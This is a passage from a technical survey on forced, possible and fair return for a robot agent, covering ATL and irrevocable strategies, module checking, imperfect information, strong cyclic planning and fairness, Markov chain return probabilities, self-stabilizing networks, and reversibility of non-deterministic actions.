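| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩GF home | true | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home | true | true | true | false |
| ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home | true | true | true | true |

Each formula in the table implies the ones below it. At K, only the plain formula for forced return is true, because the robot is already at home but the next state is the cellar.

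The graph of W, K and the cellar comes from *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, by Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga. In their version, an agent wants to be able to use a shared resource whenever she needs it, and she can preserve this ability only by never using the resource. They trace this oddity to how ATL evaluates nested formulas. The outer quantifier commits the agent to waiting forever, but ATL drops this commitment when it evaluates the inner formula, so she can choose a new strategy.

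Ågotnes and colleagues therefore define a second reading, in which strategies are *irrevocable*. Once the agent has chosen a strategy, all her other moves disappear from the model, and the inner formula is evaluated in what remains. At W, a robot committed to waiting has no transition to K left, and one committed to docking ends up in the cellar, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home becomes false. If strategies may use memory, the irrevocable reading of this formula is equivalent to ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩GF home, because the robot's moves are already fixed when the inner formula is evaluated and must themselves lead home from every state along the way.

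Ågotnes and colleagues do not think the ordinary reading is wrong, and for some purposes it is the better one. For example, people want a fire exit to stay usable without wanting anybody to use it. But to keep its battery charged, a robot has to actually go back to its charger.

ATL itself has no formula for returning infinitely often. Alur and colleagues express it in a larger logic, ATL*, which allows combinations such as GF after a single quantifier. For ATL* as a whole, model checking takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but this one property is much cheaper. A nested search computes it:

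νZ. μY. ((home ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y)).

The outer search starts with all states in a set Z. A home state is good if the robot can make sure that the next state is in Z. The inner search finds the states from which the robot can force its way to a good home state, and the outer search then removes all other states from Z before the inner search runs again. For the faulty charger, the first inner search finds only K and W. The cellar is therefore removed from Z, so K is no longer good, and the second inner search finds nothing. The algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions.

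### Forced return and module checking

Module checking lets the path home depend on what the environment does, while forced return requires a single strategy that works whatever the environment does. For EF home (some path reaches home), the two requirements are equivalent if one agent takes turns with its environment and sees the whole state. They are equivalent because the searches for safe states and for forced return use the same rule, and this can also be proved directly.

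Suppose the robot has a strategy that forces a return. In any pruned tree, following the strategy at the robot's nodes and any remaining branch at the environment's nodes gives a path that leads home, so EF home is true in that tree. If the robot has no such strategy, the environment can keep it away from home forever. When the environment prunes every branch except the ones it needs for this, no path in the remaining tree leads home, so the module check fails. A single strategy can give a path home in every pruned tree, even when those paths differ, because the robot sees each of the environment's moves and can respond to it.

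Module checking AG EF home gives the same result as checking AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home. If the robot can reach a state from which it cannot force a return, the environment can keep every branch until the robot gets there, then cut off all the paths home. If there is no such state, every node of every pruned tree still has a path home below it.

Researchers long believed that module checking was simply a special case of ATL. Jamroga and Murano found this suspicious, because module checking CTL formulas is EXPTIME-complete whereas ATL needs only polynomial time. They prove that the two frameworks really are different. The formula that separates them joins two nested claims about paths with an "or":

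AX EX p ∨ AX EX ¬p.

Consider two buildings. In the first, the robot's first step takes it to a door, and the environment decides whether the robot is at home or outside after the next step. The second building is the same except that the first step may lead to either of two such doors. Because the doors are exact copies of each other, no formula of ATL or ATL* distinguishes the two buildings. Module checking does distinguish them, using a formula which says that either the robot can get home whichever door it reaches, or it can end up outside whichever door it reaches. With one door, every environment must leave at least one of the two results possible, so the formula is true. With two doors, an environment may always open one and never open the other, which makes both halves of the formula false.

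In module checking, the environment fixes all its choices before the formula is evaluated, much like an agent with an irrevocable strategy. It may also leave several branches open at a node, whereas a strategy in ATL picks exactly one move. Jamroga and Murano show that a version of ATL with both features matches module checking exactly.

Module checking is useful for claims that depend on an assumption about the environment. Jamroga and Murano (2015) apply it to ATL formulas, with the example of a coffee machine in which a brewer pours the coffee and a milk provider adds the milk. Consider the claim that if nobody ever orders black coffee, the brewer alone can provide white coffee. In ordinary ATL the claim is trivially true, because the graph contains orders for black coffee and so the condition is false. Module checking also considers the environments in which nobody ever orders black coffee,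 and there the claim is false, because white coffee needs milk. The robot's owner could check in the same way whether the robot can force a return from L if the lift never goes down. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017) shows that module checking is EXPTIME-complete for ATL formulas, as it is for CTL. For ATL\* it takes triply exponential time, which corrects a lower figure in the 2015 paper. With a fixed formula, polynomial time is enough in both cases.

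The problem with this use of module checking, as Jamroga and Murano themselves point out, is that a robot's strategy may depend on everything the environment is going to do. Suppose the robot must choose between two doors before the environment decides which to open. Under module checking, it is true that if one of the doors is certain to open, the robot can get home, because the environment's decision is already fixed in each pruned tree and the robot can choose the right door for that tree. A real robot would have to guess, so Jamroga and Murano propose a "proactive" version in which the strategy may depend only on what has happened so far, which makes the claim false.

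### States that look alike

The robot may also have to guess because it cannot see the present state. Suppose two corridors look the same to its sensors. In the east corridor, a left turn leads home and a right turn leads to the cellar. In the west corridor, it is the other way round. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F home is true in both corridors because each has a winning strategy. But the robot would have to turn left in the east corridor and right in the west, and it cannot follow that rule if it cannot tell them apart.

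The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same move in all states that look the same to the agent. A strategy with memory must prescribe the same move after all histories that look the same. Uniformity makes sense only if the agent has the same moves available in states that look alike, since otherwise it could tell the states apart by its available moves. The robot has two uniform strategies that ignore the past, always turning left and always turning right, and neither works in both corridors.

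Whether the robot "can" get home from the east corridor depends on what "can" means. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, distinguish two senses. The robot has *objective* ability if some uniform strategy succeeds from its actual state. It has this ability in the east corridor, because always turning left succeeds from there. It has *subjective* ability if a single uniform strategy succeeds from every state it considers possible. It lacks this ability, because it might be in the west corridor. Jamroga and colleagues prefer the subjective notion, under which the agent knows that its strategy will work. They compare it to a card game in which a player needs a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents may be holding. Ordinary ATL describes what the robot might achieve if it could make "lucky guesses along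 the way".

The robot can also lack objective ability. Suppose it starts at a junction where the environment sends it into one of the corridors without letting it see which one. The robot knows that it is at the junction, so the objective and subjective notions agree there. Whichever turn it plans, the environment can choose the corridor where that turn is wrong. Ordinary ATL still counts the junction as a state with forced return, because a robot that could see everything would know which corridor it was in before turning. Memory did not help when the robot could see everything, but it can help here. If a bell rings whenever the robot enters the east corridor, a robot that remembers whether the bell rang can force a return from the junction.

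In *Module Checking for Uncertain Agents*, Jamroga and Murano note that hidden information also means one can no longer translate E as an ability of all the players together. In the east corridor, EF home is true because of the left turn. But even all the players together lack the subjective ability to get home, because the robot is one of them and still does not know which way to turn.

The same paper has an example in which the person who must trigger the recovery cannot tell when it is needed. A coffee machine has a reset button. If the customer presses it after an error, the machine returns to its initial state. Otherwise, the machine goes out of order and needs a repair crew. But to the customer, an error looks the same as a cup of coffee waiting for milk. The customer can therefore guarantee a reset after every error only by also pressing the button when the coffee is waiting for milk,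 which means never getting white coffee.

Finding out where an agent has such an ability is much harder than with full sight, because the simple backward search no longer works. Jamroga and colleagues prove that it can miss places where the agent has the ability and include places where it doesn't. Suppose a red door leads only to the east corridor. A robot at the red door can plan to go through and turn left, which is certain to bring it home. But the search never adds the east corridor, because a robot that finds itself there can't rule out being in the west one, so the search misses the red door as well. The search also includes home from the start, which is a mistake if home looks exactly like the cellar and no strategy succeeds from both.

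Alur and colleagues show that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, even for a fixed formula, when one player sees only part of the state and remembers everything it has seen. The problem is undecidable for several players who cooperate but see different things, so no algorithm can correctly answer, for every such game, whether a group of players can force the game into a given set of states. Alur and colleagues attribute the undecidability proof to Mihalis Yannakakis. One example of such a game is a team of robots, each with its own cameras, that has to bring one of its members home. If the robots must use strategies without memory, the problem becomes decidable because there are only finitely many strategies to try, but this restriction may exclude the only ones that work.

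Jamroga and colleagues suggest computing upper and lower bounds on the answer instead. If a robot with full sight could not force a return, a robot that sees less cannot either, and this test takes only linear time. For a single robot, a modified backward search that starts from the states where the robot *knows* it is at home gives a lower bound. The robot can force a return from every state this search finds, but the search may miss other such states. In the two-corridor example, the full-sight test includes both corridors and the modified search finds neither, so it is still necessary to search for a uniform strategy directly.

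## Return by repeated attempts: what fairness adds

The robot at C cannot force a return, because it may find the door shut every time it tries. In most buildings, though, a robot that keeps trying soon gets through. Most people at the door are neither opponents, as forced return assumes, nor helpers, as possible return assumes.

Many useful actions may have to be tried repeatedly before they succeed. Daniele, Traverso and Vardi (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, had in mind plans such as trying to pick up a block until it works. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, use the examples of cracking a coconut and building a house of cards. If a blow doesn't crack the coconut, nothing has changed and one can hit it again. If the house of cards collapses, the builder is further from the goal than before. In both cases, some situations may recur many times, and no fixed number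 of steps is certain to be enough.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan for actions with uncertain outcomes. A *weak* plan has some chance of success, and a *strong* plan is certain to succeed. A *strong cyclic* plan works by trial and error. While the agent follows it, the agent can always still finish, and it finishes only at its goal.

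In *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning*, Baral, Eiter and Zhao (2005) turn these descriptions into conditions on a graph. The graph contains every state the agent can reach while following the plan and the transitions that can occur on the way. The plan stops wherever it prescribes no action.

- The plan is weak if every starting state has a path to a home state where the plan stops.
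- It is strong cyclic if it stops only at home and every state in the graph has a path to a place where it stops.
- It is strong if it stops only at home and the graph has no cycles.

Suppose the robot at C plans to try the door until it is at H and then stop. The graph of this plan has two transitions, from C to C and from C to H. The loop at C means that the plan isn't strong, but it is strong cyclic. At L the robot can only plan to ride, which is a weak plan because the ride may end in the cellar, and no path leads home from there.

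| Kind of plan | Notion of return | Where the robot has such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | possible return | H, S, C, L |
| Strong cyclic | return under fairness | H, S, C |
| Strong | forced return | H, S |

*Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) reports that Daniele and colleagues originally defined a strong cyclic plan by the formula AG EF home. They applied it to the graph of the plan, which leaves out moves the agent will never make. Later work weakened the formula to require a path home only until the agent gets there. A robot that tries the door until it is home and then takes the lift satisfies only the weaker formula. The original formula is the right one for a robot that must return repeatedly.

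To find out where a strong cyclic plan exists, one can search for the largest set of states in which the agent can keep itself while a path home remains. In the notation of the earlier searches, this is

νZ. μY. (home ∨ Try(Z, Y)),

where Try(Z, Y) contains the states in which the agent has an action with all its outcomes in Z and at least one in Y. In the building, Z starts as the set of all five states. The inner search finds H, S, C and L, so X drops out of Z. The ride in the lift now has an outcome outside Z, and the next inner search finds only H, S and C. After that, nothing changes.

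The search for AG EF home on the whole building returned the empty set because it counted the robot's own bad moves. This search keeps H, since the robot at H need not go to L. It also gives a more useful rule for choosing moves than forced return did. The robot may go to the corridor or the door but must stay away from the lift.

Baral and colleagues prove that one can compute a strong cyclic plan in polynomial time if the graph is written out state by state. The difficulty is again the number of states. D'Ippolito and colleagues note that when yes-or-no variables describe the states, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, whereas planning with single-outcome actions is only PSPACE-complete.

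### Which paths are fair

The graph of the robot's plan at C still contains the path C, C, C, …, on which the robot never gets home. Planners exclude this path by assuming *fairness*. A path is fair if, whenever the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, every possible outcome of that action in that state also occurs infinitely often. On the path C, C, C, … the robot tries the door infinitely often and never gets through, so the path is unfair. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) still uses strong cyclic plans as its solutions and explicitly assumes fairness.

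D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that, in a system with finitely many states, a memoryless plan is strong cyclic if and only if it leads home on every fair path.

For one direction, take a strong cyclic plan and suppose that some fair path never gets home. There are finitely many states, so some state q occurs infinitely often on the fair path. The graph of the plan contains a path from q to home. Let q₁ be the state after q on that path. The agent takes the same action at every visit to q, and q₁ is a possible outcome of that action, so by fairness q₁ also occurs infinitely often on the fair path. Repeating this argument for each later state on the path from q to home shows that the fair path reaches home, which contradicts the supposition.

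For the other direction, suppose the plan is not strong cyclic. Then the agent may reach a trap in the plan's graph without having been home. From there, one can continue the path so that every outcome occurs again and again. The resulting path is fair and never leads home.

The words "in the same state" matter, as D'Ippolito and colleagues show with two coins. An agent wants both coins to show heads. It picks them both up, flips the first and then the second, and starts again if either shows tails. Suppose the first coin lands heads and the second tails in every odd round, and the reverse happens in every even round. Each coin lands heads infinitely often and tails infinitely often, but the agent never gets two heads. If fairness applied only to actions, this path would count as fair. The definition above excludes it because the agent flips the second coin infinitely often while the first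 shows heads, but the second never lands heads in that state.

Fairness is a claim about infinite paths, so no finite record can confirm or refute it. After a thousand failures at the door, the robot may still be on a fair path. For the same reason, fairness sets no limit on the number of attempts before success. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) therefore treats the worst-case cost of a plan with a loop as unbounded, even if the plan is certain to succeed under fairness.

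### Why repeated chances are enough in a finite system

One good reason to believe that a path will be fair is that its outcomes are random. Suppose that each outcome at the door has a fixed probability. If the robot follows a memoryless plan, its movements form a *Markov chain*, a system in which the probability of each transition depends only on the present state. If the chain has finitely many states, and home remains reachable from every state the robot can get to, the robot returns with probability one.

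To prove this, let n be the number of states and p the smallest probability of any transition that can occur at all.

1. From any state that the robot can get to, the shortest path home has fewer than n steps, because a shortest path never visits a state twice.
2. Each step on this path has a probability of at least p. The robot therefore gets home within the next n steps with a probability of at least pⁿ.
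3. If it hasn't been home by then, it is in some other state with a path home, and the same bound applies to the next n steps, whatever happened before.
4. The probability of missing home in k successive blocks of n steps is therefore at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ. Since pⁿ is greater than zero, this bound approaches zero as k grows.

Without the lift and the cellar, the building has three states. If the door opens on half of all tries, then n = 3 and p = 0.5, so each block of three steps succeeds with probability at least 1/8. The probability that k blocks all fail is at most (7/8)ᵏ, which falls below 1% after 35 blocks, or 105 steps. The actual probability of failure falls below 1% after only seven tries at the door, when it is 1/128. The proof allows for the worst possible arrangement of three states, so it shows that the robot will return but gives a poor estimate of when.

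The converse is also true. If the robot can reach a trap before it has been home, there is a positive probability that it does so and never returns. In a finite chain, a memoryless plan therefore returns almost surely exactly when it is strong cyclic. Whether return is almost sure depends only on which probabilities are zero. If a door opens with probability 1/1000 on each try, the robot still gets through eventually with probability one, just as it would if the probability were 1/2, but it needs a thousand tries on average instead of two.

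The path C, C, C, … remains possible in this model but has probability zero, so almost-sure return is weaker than forced return.

### Where the argument fails

The proof depends on there being a largest distance from home and a smallest probability. Without them, the agent may never return, even if there is always a path home.

Suppose the robot keeps a list of jobs, and home is the empty list. At each step, it finishes a job with probability 1/3, or a new one arrives with probability 2/3. The list can grow without limit, so the chain has infinitely many states, one for each number of jobs. A path leads home from every state, because the robot may finish one job after another.

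Let r be the probability that the list ever becomes shorter by one. Either this happens in the next step, with probability 1/3, or a job arrives and the list then has to become shorter by one twice. So

r = 1/3 + (2/3)r².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/2, and the correct one is 1/2. Let rₘ be the probability that the list becomes shorter within m steps. It starts at 0, and if rₘ is at most 1/2, then rₘ₊₁ is at most 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/2. So the probability never exceeds 1/2, which rules out 1. A robot with i jobs has to shorten its list i times, so it gets home with probability (1/2)ⁱ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten jobs.

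Fairness does not help here either. If jobs keep arriving and the robot never finishes one, each length of the list occurs only once. No state occurs infinitely often, so the path is fair by definition.

If the list can hold only twenty jobs and the robot rejects any others, the chain is finite again and return has probability one. But a robot that starts with a single job needs 3(2²⁰ − 1) steps on average to return. That is more than three million steps, or about six years at one step per minute. Almost-sure return in a finite model may have little practical use when steps away from home are more likely than steps towards it.

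*Decisive Markov Chains* (Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr, 2007) studies which infinite chains behave like finite ones. A chain is *decisive* for a set of target states if, with probability one, it reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. All finite chains are decisive, but the chain of job lists is not. According to *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024), the correctness of some algorithms for infinite chains depends on decisiveness.

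Abdulla and colleagues give two sufficient conditions. The first is that the chain has a *finite attractor*, a finite set of states that it eventually reaches with probability one from every state. Their models of networks that randomly lose messages have one. The second is that there is a number α greater than zero such that, from every state, the probability of ever reaching the target is either zero or at least α. The job list does not meet the second condition, because (1/2)ⁱ falls below any α as i grows. A reset would fix this. If somebody deletes all the jobs with probability 1/100 in each step, the probability that the robot is still away from home after k steps is at most 0.99ᵏ, however long its list was.

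The number of places can also be finite while the chances shrink. Suppose the robot damages the lock a little at each try, so that try number k succeeds with probability 1/(k + 1)². The successive chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first K tries all fail with probability

(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = (K + 2) / (2(K + 1)),

which approaches 1/2. Every single try could succeed, yet the robot stays outside forever with probability 1/2. The graph with one state for the door hides the cause, because the probability now depends on the number of tries. A model that records this number has infinitely many states.

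Shrinking chances don't always rule out return. If try number k succeeds with probability 1/(k + 1), the first K tries all fail with probability 1/(K + 1), which approaches zero. But the assumption in Nebel and Mattmüller's slides, that every outcome has a probability greater than zero, is not enough by itself. It is enough if those probabilities are also fixed or have a positive lower bound.

An opponent at the door need not behave fairly. If the guard never opens the door to robots, the robot can count only on forced return, unless somebody can make the guard open the door from time to time.

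### Fair paths and fair chances

So far, repeated attempts have been justified either by excluding unfair paths or by assigning probabilities and ignoring paths that together have probability zero. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) calls the first assumption *state-action fairness*, which is an example of language-theoretic fairness, and the second *stochastic fairness*. A planner who assumes stochastic fairness needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities.

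For a memoryless plan that has to reach home, the two assumptions give the same answer, because under either one the plan succeeds exactly when it is strong cyclic. They can give different answers for goals about the order of events. Aminof and colleagues use a system structured like three rooms in a row. The robot always moves from the left or right room to the middle, and from the middle it may end up in either of the others. The goal is to be in the left room and to be there again two steps later.

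The robot achieves this with probability one if chance decides where it goes from the middle room. But it could repeat the cycle left, middle, right, middle forever. This path satisfies state-action fairness because it uses both transitions out of the middle room infinitely often, yet the robot always visits the right room between two visits to the left.

Aminof and colleagues found three published algorithms that assume state-action fairness but are correct only for stochastic fairness. One is in *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners* (Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2013), and another is by De Giacomo and Rubin themselves. All three extend the state with a record of progress towards the goal. In the example, the middle room would become two states, depending on whether the robot came from the left or the right. Fairness in the larger model would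 then require a robot that came from the left to go back there sometimes, which the original assumption did not require. Adding memory to the model changes which paths are fair under state-action fairness, but it does not change the probabilities.

The same effect can occur when the goal is to get home. Suppose the left room has an exit that leads home, and the robot plans to use it only if it was also in the left room two steps earlier. The robot gets home with probability one, but on the fair path above it never uses the exit. Aminof and colleagues state that the two kinds of fairness agree on reaching a target for every plan with finite memory, but this example shows that their statement is too general. The error does not matter for finding a plan, because if any plan gets the robot home with probability one in a finite system, a memoryless plan does too, and that memoryless plan also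 works under state-action fairness.

Anyone who wants to guarantee more than reaching home, such as a return by a particular route, has to say which kind of fairness the guarantee assumes. Aminof and colleagues conclude that stochastic fairness is the better behaved of the two kinds.

### Networks that recover from any state

Researchers in distributed computing reached the same distinctions by studying networks of machines that should resume correct behaviour after a fault leaves them in an arbitrary state. Home is the set of legitimate states, and once the network is in this set, it must stay there. Each machine's program is fixed. A *scheduler* plays the role of the environment by choosing which of the machines that are ready to act go next.

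*Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) compares three guarantees. A network is *self-stabilizing* if it reaches a legitimate state from every state, whatever the scheduler does within its rules. It is *probabilistically self-stabilizing* if it does so with probability one. It is *weakly stabilizing* if, from every state, at least one possible execution leads to a legitimate state. The paper describes the scheduler as an adversary in self-stabilization and as a friend in weak stabilization.

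In *The Theory of Weak Stabilization*, Gouda (2001) linked possible and certain recovery by proving that a weakly stabilizing system with finitely many states reaches a legitimate state on every execution that is fair to transitions. An execution is fair in this sense if, whenever a state occurs infinitely often, so does every transition from it. Like the proof for strong cyclic plans, Gouda's proof follows the path from a recurring state to a legitimate one. Devismes and colleagues add that, for a deterministic program with finitely many states, stabilization under Gouda's fairness is equivalent to probabilistic self-stabilization under a scheduler that chooses at random.

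Strong fairness, a more familiar kind, is too weak for this result. A scheduler is usually called strongly fair if every machine that is ready infinitely often eventually gets to act. Devismes and colleagues consider a ring of six machines that pass a token around. There should be one token, but a fault has left two, on opposite sides of the ring. If one token catches up with the other, only one remains. A scheduler that alternates between the tokens lets every machine act again and again, but neither token ever catches up. Gouda's fairness excludes this execution because in some recurring states the same token could move twice in a row but never does. A random scheduler sometimes moves one token several times in a row, so the tokens eventually meet with probability one.

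Gouda had a practical reason to prefer the weaker property. Real machines often read values that are slightly out of date, and he shows that such a delay can destroy stabilization. In his example, two variables become equal because each can copy the other. If one of them is read through a delayed copy, they can keep copying old values forever and never become equal. Weak stabilization still holds with the added delay if the set of legitimate states is suitably adjusted. A proof of forced return may therefore fail on a real machine if the model left out a delay, while a return that relies on fairness can still be valid.

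Sometimes the machines can supply the necessary randomness themselves. Suppose two identical machines must choose a leader. Each has a bit, and if the bits differ, the machine whose bit is 1 leads. If the bits are equal, both machines can flip theirs. The tie is broken when only one of them acts, but if they always act at the same moment, the bits stay equal forever. Devismes and colleagues have each machine toss a fair coin and act only on heads. Exactly one machine then acts with probability 1/2, so the bits are still equal after k rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ. They prove that this change turns any weakly stabilizing program with finitely many states into a probabilistically self-stabilizing one, whether the machines act all at once or a random scheduler selects them.

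The robot could use the same trick at a door with a timetable. If the door is open only in even minutes and the robot tries it only in odd minutes, the robot never gets through. If it tosses a coin after each failure to decide whether to wait one or two minutes, it gets through with probability one. The coin works because the timetable does not depend on when the robot tries the door. It can fail against a guard who watches the robot and shuts the door whenever it arrives.

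## Undoing a single action whose outcome is uncertain

In the robot's building, home was a fixed place chosen in advance. But when people call an action reversible, they usually mean that the agent can put everything back as it was before the action. Home is then the state in which the agent acted, so it differs from one occasion to the next. Eiter, Erdem and Faber, in *On Reversing Actions*, distinguish this problem from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown.

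Being able to undo an action is different from being able to return home. A robot that rolls out of its delivery crate and into H cannot get back into the crate, but it is at home. In the cellar, waiting is reversible because it changes nothing, but it does not help the robot get home. Still, if a robot can undo every action it has taken, it can return to where it started. A reversible action therefore cannot lead into a dead end unless the agent was already in one, which makes such actions attractive to an agent that has to act before it has finished planning.

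### Weak and strong reversal

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to actions with several possible outcomes. The actions that the agent uses to undo the original action may also have several possible outcomes. As before, a policy stops in any state for which it prescribes no action. Let s be the state in which the agent takes the original action.

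- The action is *weakly reversible* from s if there is a policy that, after every possible outcome, has at least one path that leads to s and stops there.
- It is *strongly reversible* from s if there is a policy that, after every possible outcome, can stop only at s and can still reach s from every state it passes through.
- It is *irreversible* from s if there is not even a weak policy.

Even under the weak definition, an action is irreversible if any of its outcomes leaves no way back. Riding the lift is irreversible because the robot cannot get back to L from the cellar, although it could easily do so from H. But going from H to L is weakly reversible, since riding the lift may bring the robot back to H.

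Med and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a room that has a door and a window. The door is open or closed, and the window is open, closed or broken. An agent can air the room whenever the window is closed, which opens both the window and the door. An attempt to close either one can fail. A failed attempt leaves the door open but breaks the window, which cannot be repaired.

Suppose the door and the window were both closed before the agent aired the room. To undo the airing, the agent can close the door, trying again if necessary, and then close the window. If the door was already open before the airing, the agent closes only the window. In both cases the window may break when the agent closes it, so airing the room is weakly but not strongly reversible. Closing the window is irreversible because one of its two outcomes is a broken window.

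In a second version of the example, the window can break only in a draught, so closing it is safe when the door is closed. If both were closed at the start, the agent can now strongly undo the airing by closing the door and then the window. But if the door was open at the start, strong reversal still fails. The only action that opens the door also opens the window, so the agent would have to close the window while the door is open and might break it. The same action can thus be strongly reversible in some states but not in others.

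The word "strong" is misleading here because, in the planning terms introduced earlier, a strong plan has no cycles and forces a return. Med and colleagues note that their "strong" matches Cimatti and colleagues' "strong cyclic", so it relies on fairness. In the draught example, the door may stay open through any number of attempts, and the guarantee assumes only that it doesn't do so forever. If somebody is holding the door open, a "strongly reversible" airing may never be undone. Readers who see an action described as strongly reversible should therefore check who or what decides the outcomes of the actions that reverse it.

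### One policy for every state

An action is *universally* reversible if it is reversible from every state in which the agent can take it. It is *uniformly* reversible over a set of states if a single policy undoes it from all of them. Without uniformity, each state may have its own policy, and the agent has to remember where it started to pick the right one. Either requirement can be combined with weak or strong reversal.

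"Every state" includes every combination of values that the variables could take, even combinations that never occur. Such an impossible state can be the only reason an action is not universally reversible. The usual solution is to require reversal only from states that satisfy some formula φ. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) recommends this especially for formulas that encode the natural constraints of a domain.

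Tossing a coin is universally but not uniformly reversible. If the coin showed heads before the toss, the policy "toss while it shows tails" restores heads. If it showed tails, "toss while it shows heads" restores tails. Both policies are strong, since under fairness each side comes up eventually. But no single policy works for both cases, because a policy must stop at the side it has to restore. A policy for both would have to stop immediately in either state, so it could never correct a toss that came out wrong. Merging the two policies also fails, because the merged policy tosses the coin in both states and never stops.

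In general, a reverse policy cannot prescribe any action in a state that it might have to restore. A universal uniform policy must therefore stop in every state where the agent could take the original action. In this example, the agent can toss a coin in any state, so the policy must stop in every state.

Airing the room is weakly reversible from both of its starting states by a single policy. When the door and the window are both open, the policy permits closing either one, and when only the window is open, it prescribes closing the window. From the state with both open, one path ends with only the door open and another ends with both closed, which satisfies the definition for both starting states. But an agent following this policy can still fail to restore its starting state, because the right first action depends on whether the door was open before. In practice, even a uniform weak policy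 may therefore require the agent to remember where it started. Canonaco and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest choosing the action with the state to be restored in mind.

### What an action erases

No single policy can strongly reverse airing the room, even if the window is unbreakable. The room can be aired whether the door starts open or closed, and the door ends up open either way, so nothing in the room afterwards shows which position to restore.

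Med and colleagues prove this for any action that changes a variable not mentioned in its *precondition*, the list of values that must hold before the agent can take the action.

1. Take two states that permit the action and differ only in the value of this variable. There are two such states as long as the variable has at least two possible values.
2. The outcome that sets the variable leads from both of them to the same state.
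3. From that common state, a strong policy for the first starting state may stop only there, and one for the second may stop only at the second. No policy can do both.

With the unbreakable window, airing is still strongly reversible from each starting state separately. An agent that remembers the door's old position can restore it, although the state after airing no longer records that position. The designer can recover this information by splitting the action in two, "air the room with the door open" and "air the room with the door closed". Each version then has the door's position in its precondition, and each has its own reverse policy that doesn't require memory of earlier states.

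The proof does not carry over to weak reversal, because a weak policy may stop in any of several states. The paper's counterexample is a bowling alley. After rolling a ball, the agent can reset the pins so that they all stand again. A roll can knock over none, some or all of the standing pins. A lucky roll after a reset could therefore recreate any earlier arrangement, so rolling the ball weakly undoes the reset from every state. This is not a reliable way to return to a particular arrangement, since ten pins have 1,024 possible arrangements.

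By the definitions, though, the reset is even strongly reversible if each arrangement may have its own policy. The agent rolls and compares the result with the target arrangement. If they differ, it resets the pins and rolls again. Under fairness, it eventually reaches the target. If all arrangements were equally likely, it would need 1,024 rolls on average.

### Why weak policies are easier to combine

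A planner may find one reverse policy for each outcome of an action, or for each group of starting states, and then want to merge them. For weak reversal, adding instructions to a policy does almost no harm, because every path that the old policy permitted remains, including the one that leads back. Med and colleagues prove that a weak reverse policy remains one if and only if none of the added instructions apply in states where the agent should stop, since they would make it move on.

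Merging two strong policies can add paths that break strong reversal. Suppose the policies share a state, and from there the first leads back to its own starting state while the second leads elsewhere. The merged policy permits both moves, so an agent that needed to return to the first policy's starting state may end up elsewhere. The theorem for strong policies therefore also requires that no state be assigned actions by both policies, so that each reversal follows its own policy until it is finished.

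When two strong policies never specify actions for the same state, merging them can give a universal policy even if neither is universal alone. In one example, an agent can always move from location A to B and from C to A, but a switch determines whether it can move from B to A or from B to C. One policy undoes the move from A to B by going straight back when the switch allows it, and the other goes through C when the switch is in the other position. They don't overlap because the switch position is part of the state. The merged policy undoes the move in either position.

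The switch is not in the precondition of the move from A to B, so an automatic test that looks only at the variables in the precondition would miss it. For actions with a single outcome, *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) showed that looking at those variables is enough. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road. The test can ignore the packages, because whether one fixed sequence of actions always undoes the drive depends only on the roads. If some route leads from B back to A, the drive is universally and uniformly reversible. Otherwise, it is irreversible.

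With policies, the test can show that an action can be undone, but not that it can't. If a policy that uses only the variables in the precondition undoes the action from one state, it does so from every state, since nothing else can affect it. If the search finds no such policy, one that uses other variables may still exist, as in the example with the switch. A fixed sequence of actions could not use the switch, because its actions don't depend on what the agent finds.

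### The cost of checking

*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) settles most questions about how hard these properties are to test in domains described by variables rather than by listing every state.

| | Weak reversal | Strong reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Each starting state may have its own policy | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| One policy for all starting states | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME |

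The same bounds apply whether one asks about all states or only those that satisfy a formula. Weak reversibility is as hard as finding an ordinary plan when each action has only one outcome. An algorithm can check one starting state and one outcome at a time. It guesses the next action and its result, discards the previous state, and continues until it gets back to the start. It stores only a few states at once, so it needs little memory even if there are exponentially many starting states to check. Requiring one policy for all starting states adds little work, because the algorithm only has to reject paths that pass through a state where a reversal must stop. The remaining paths can then be merged.

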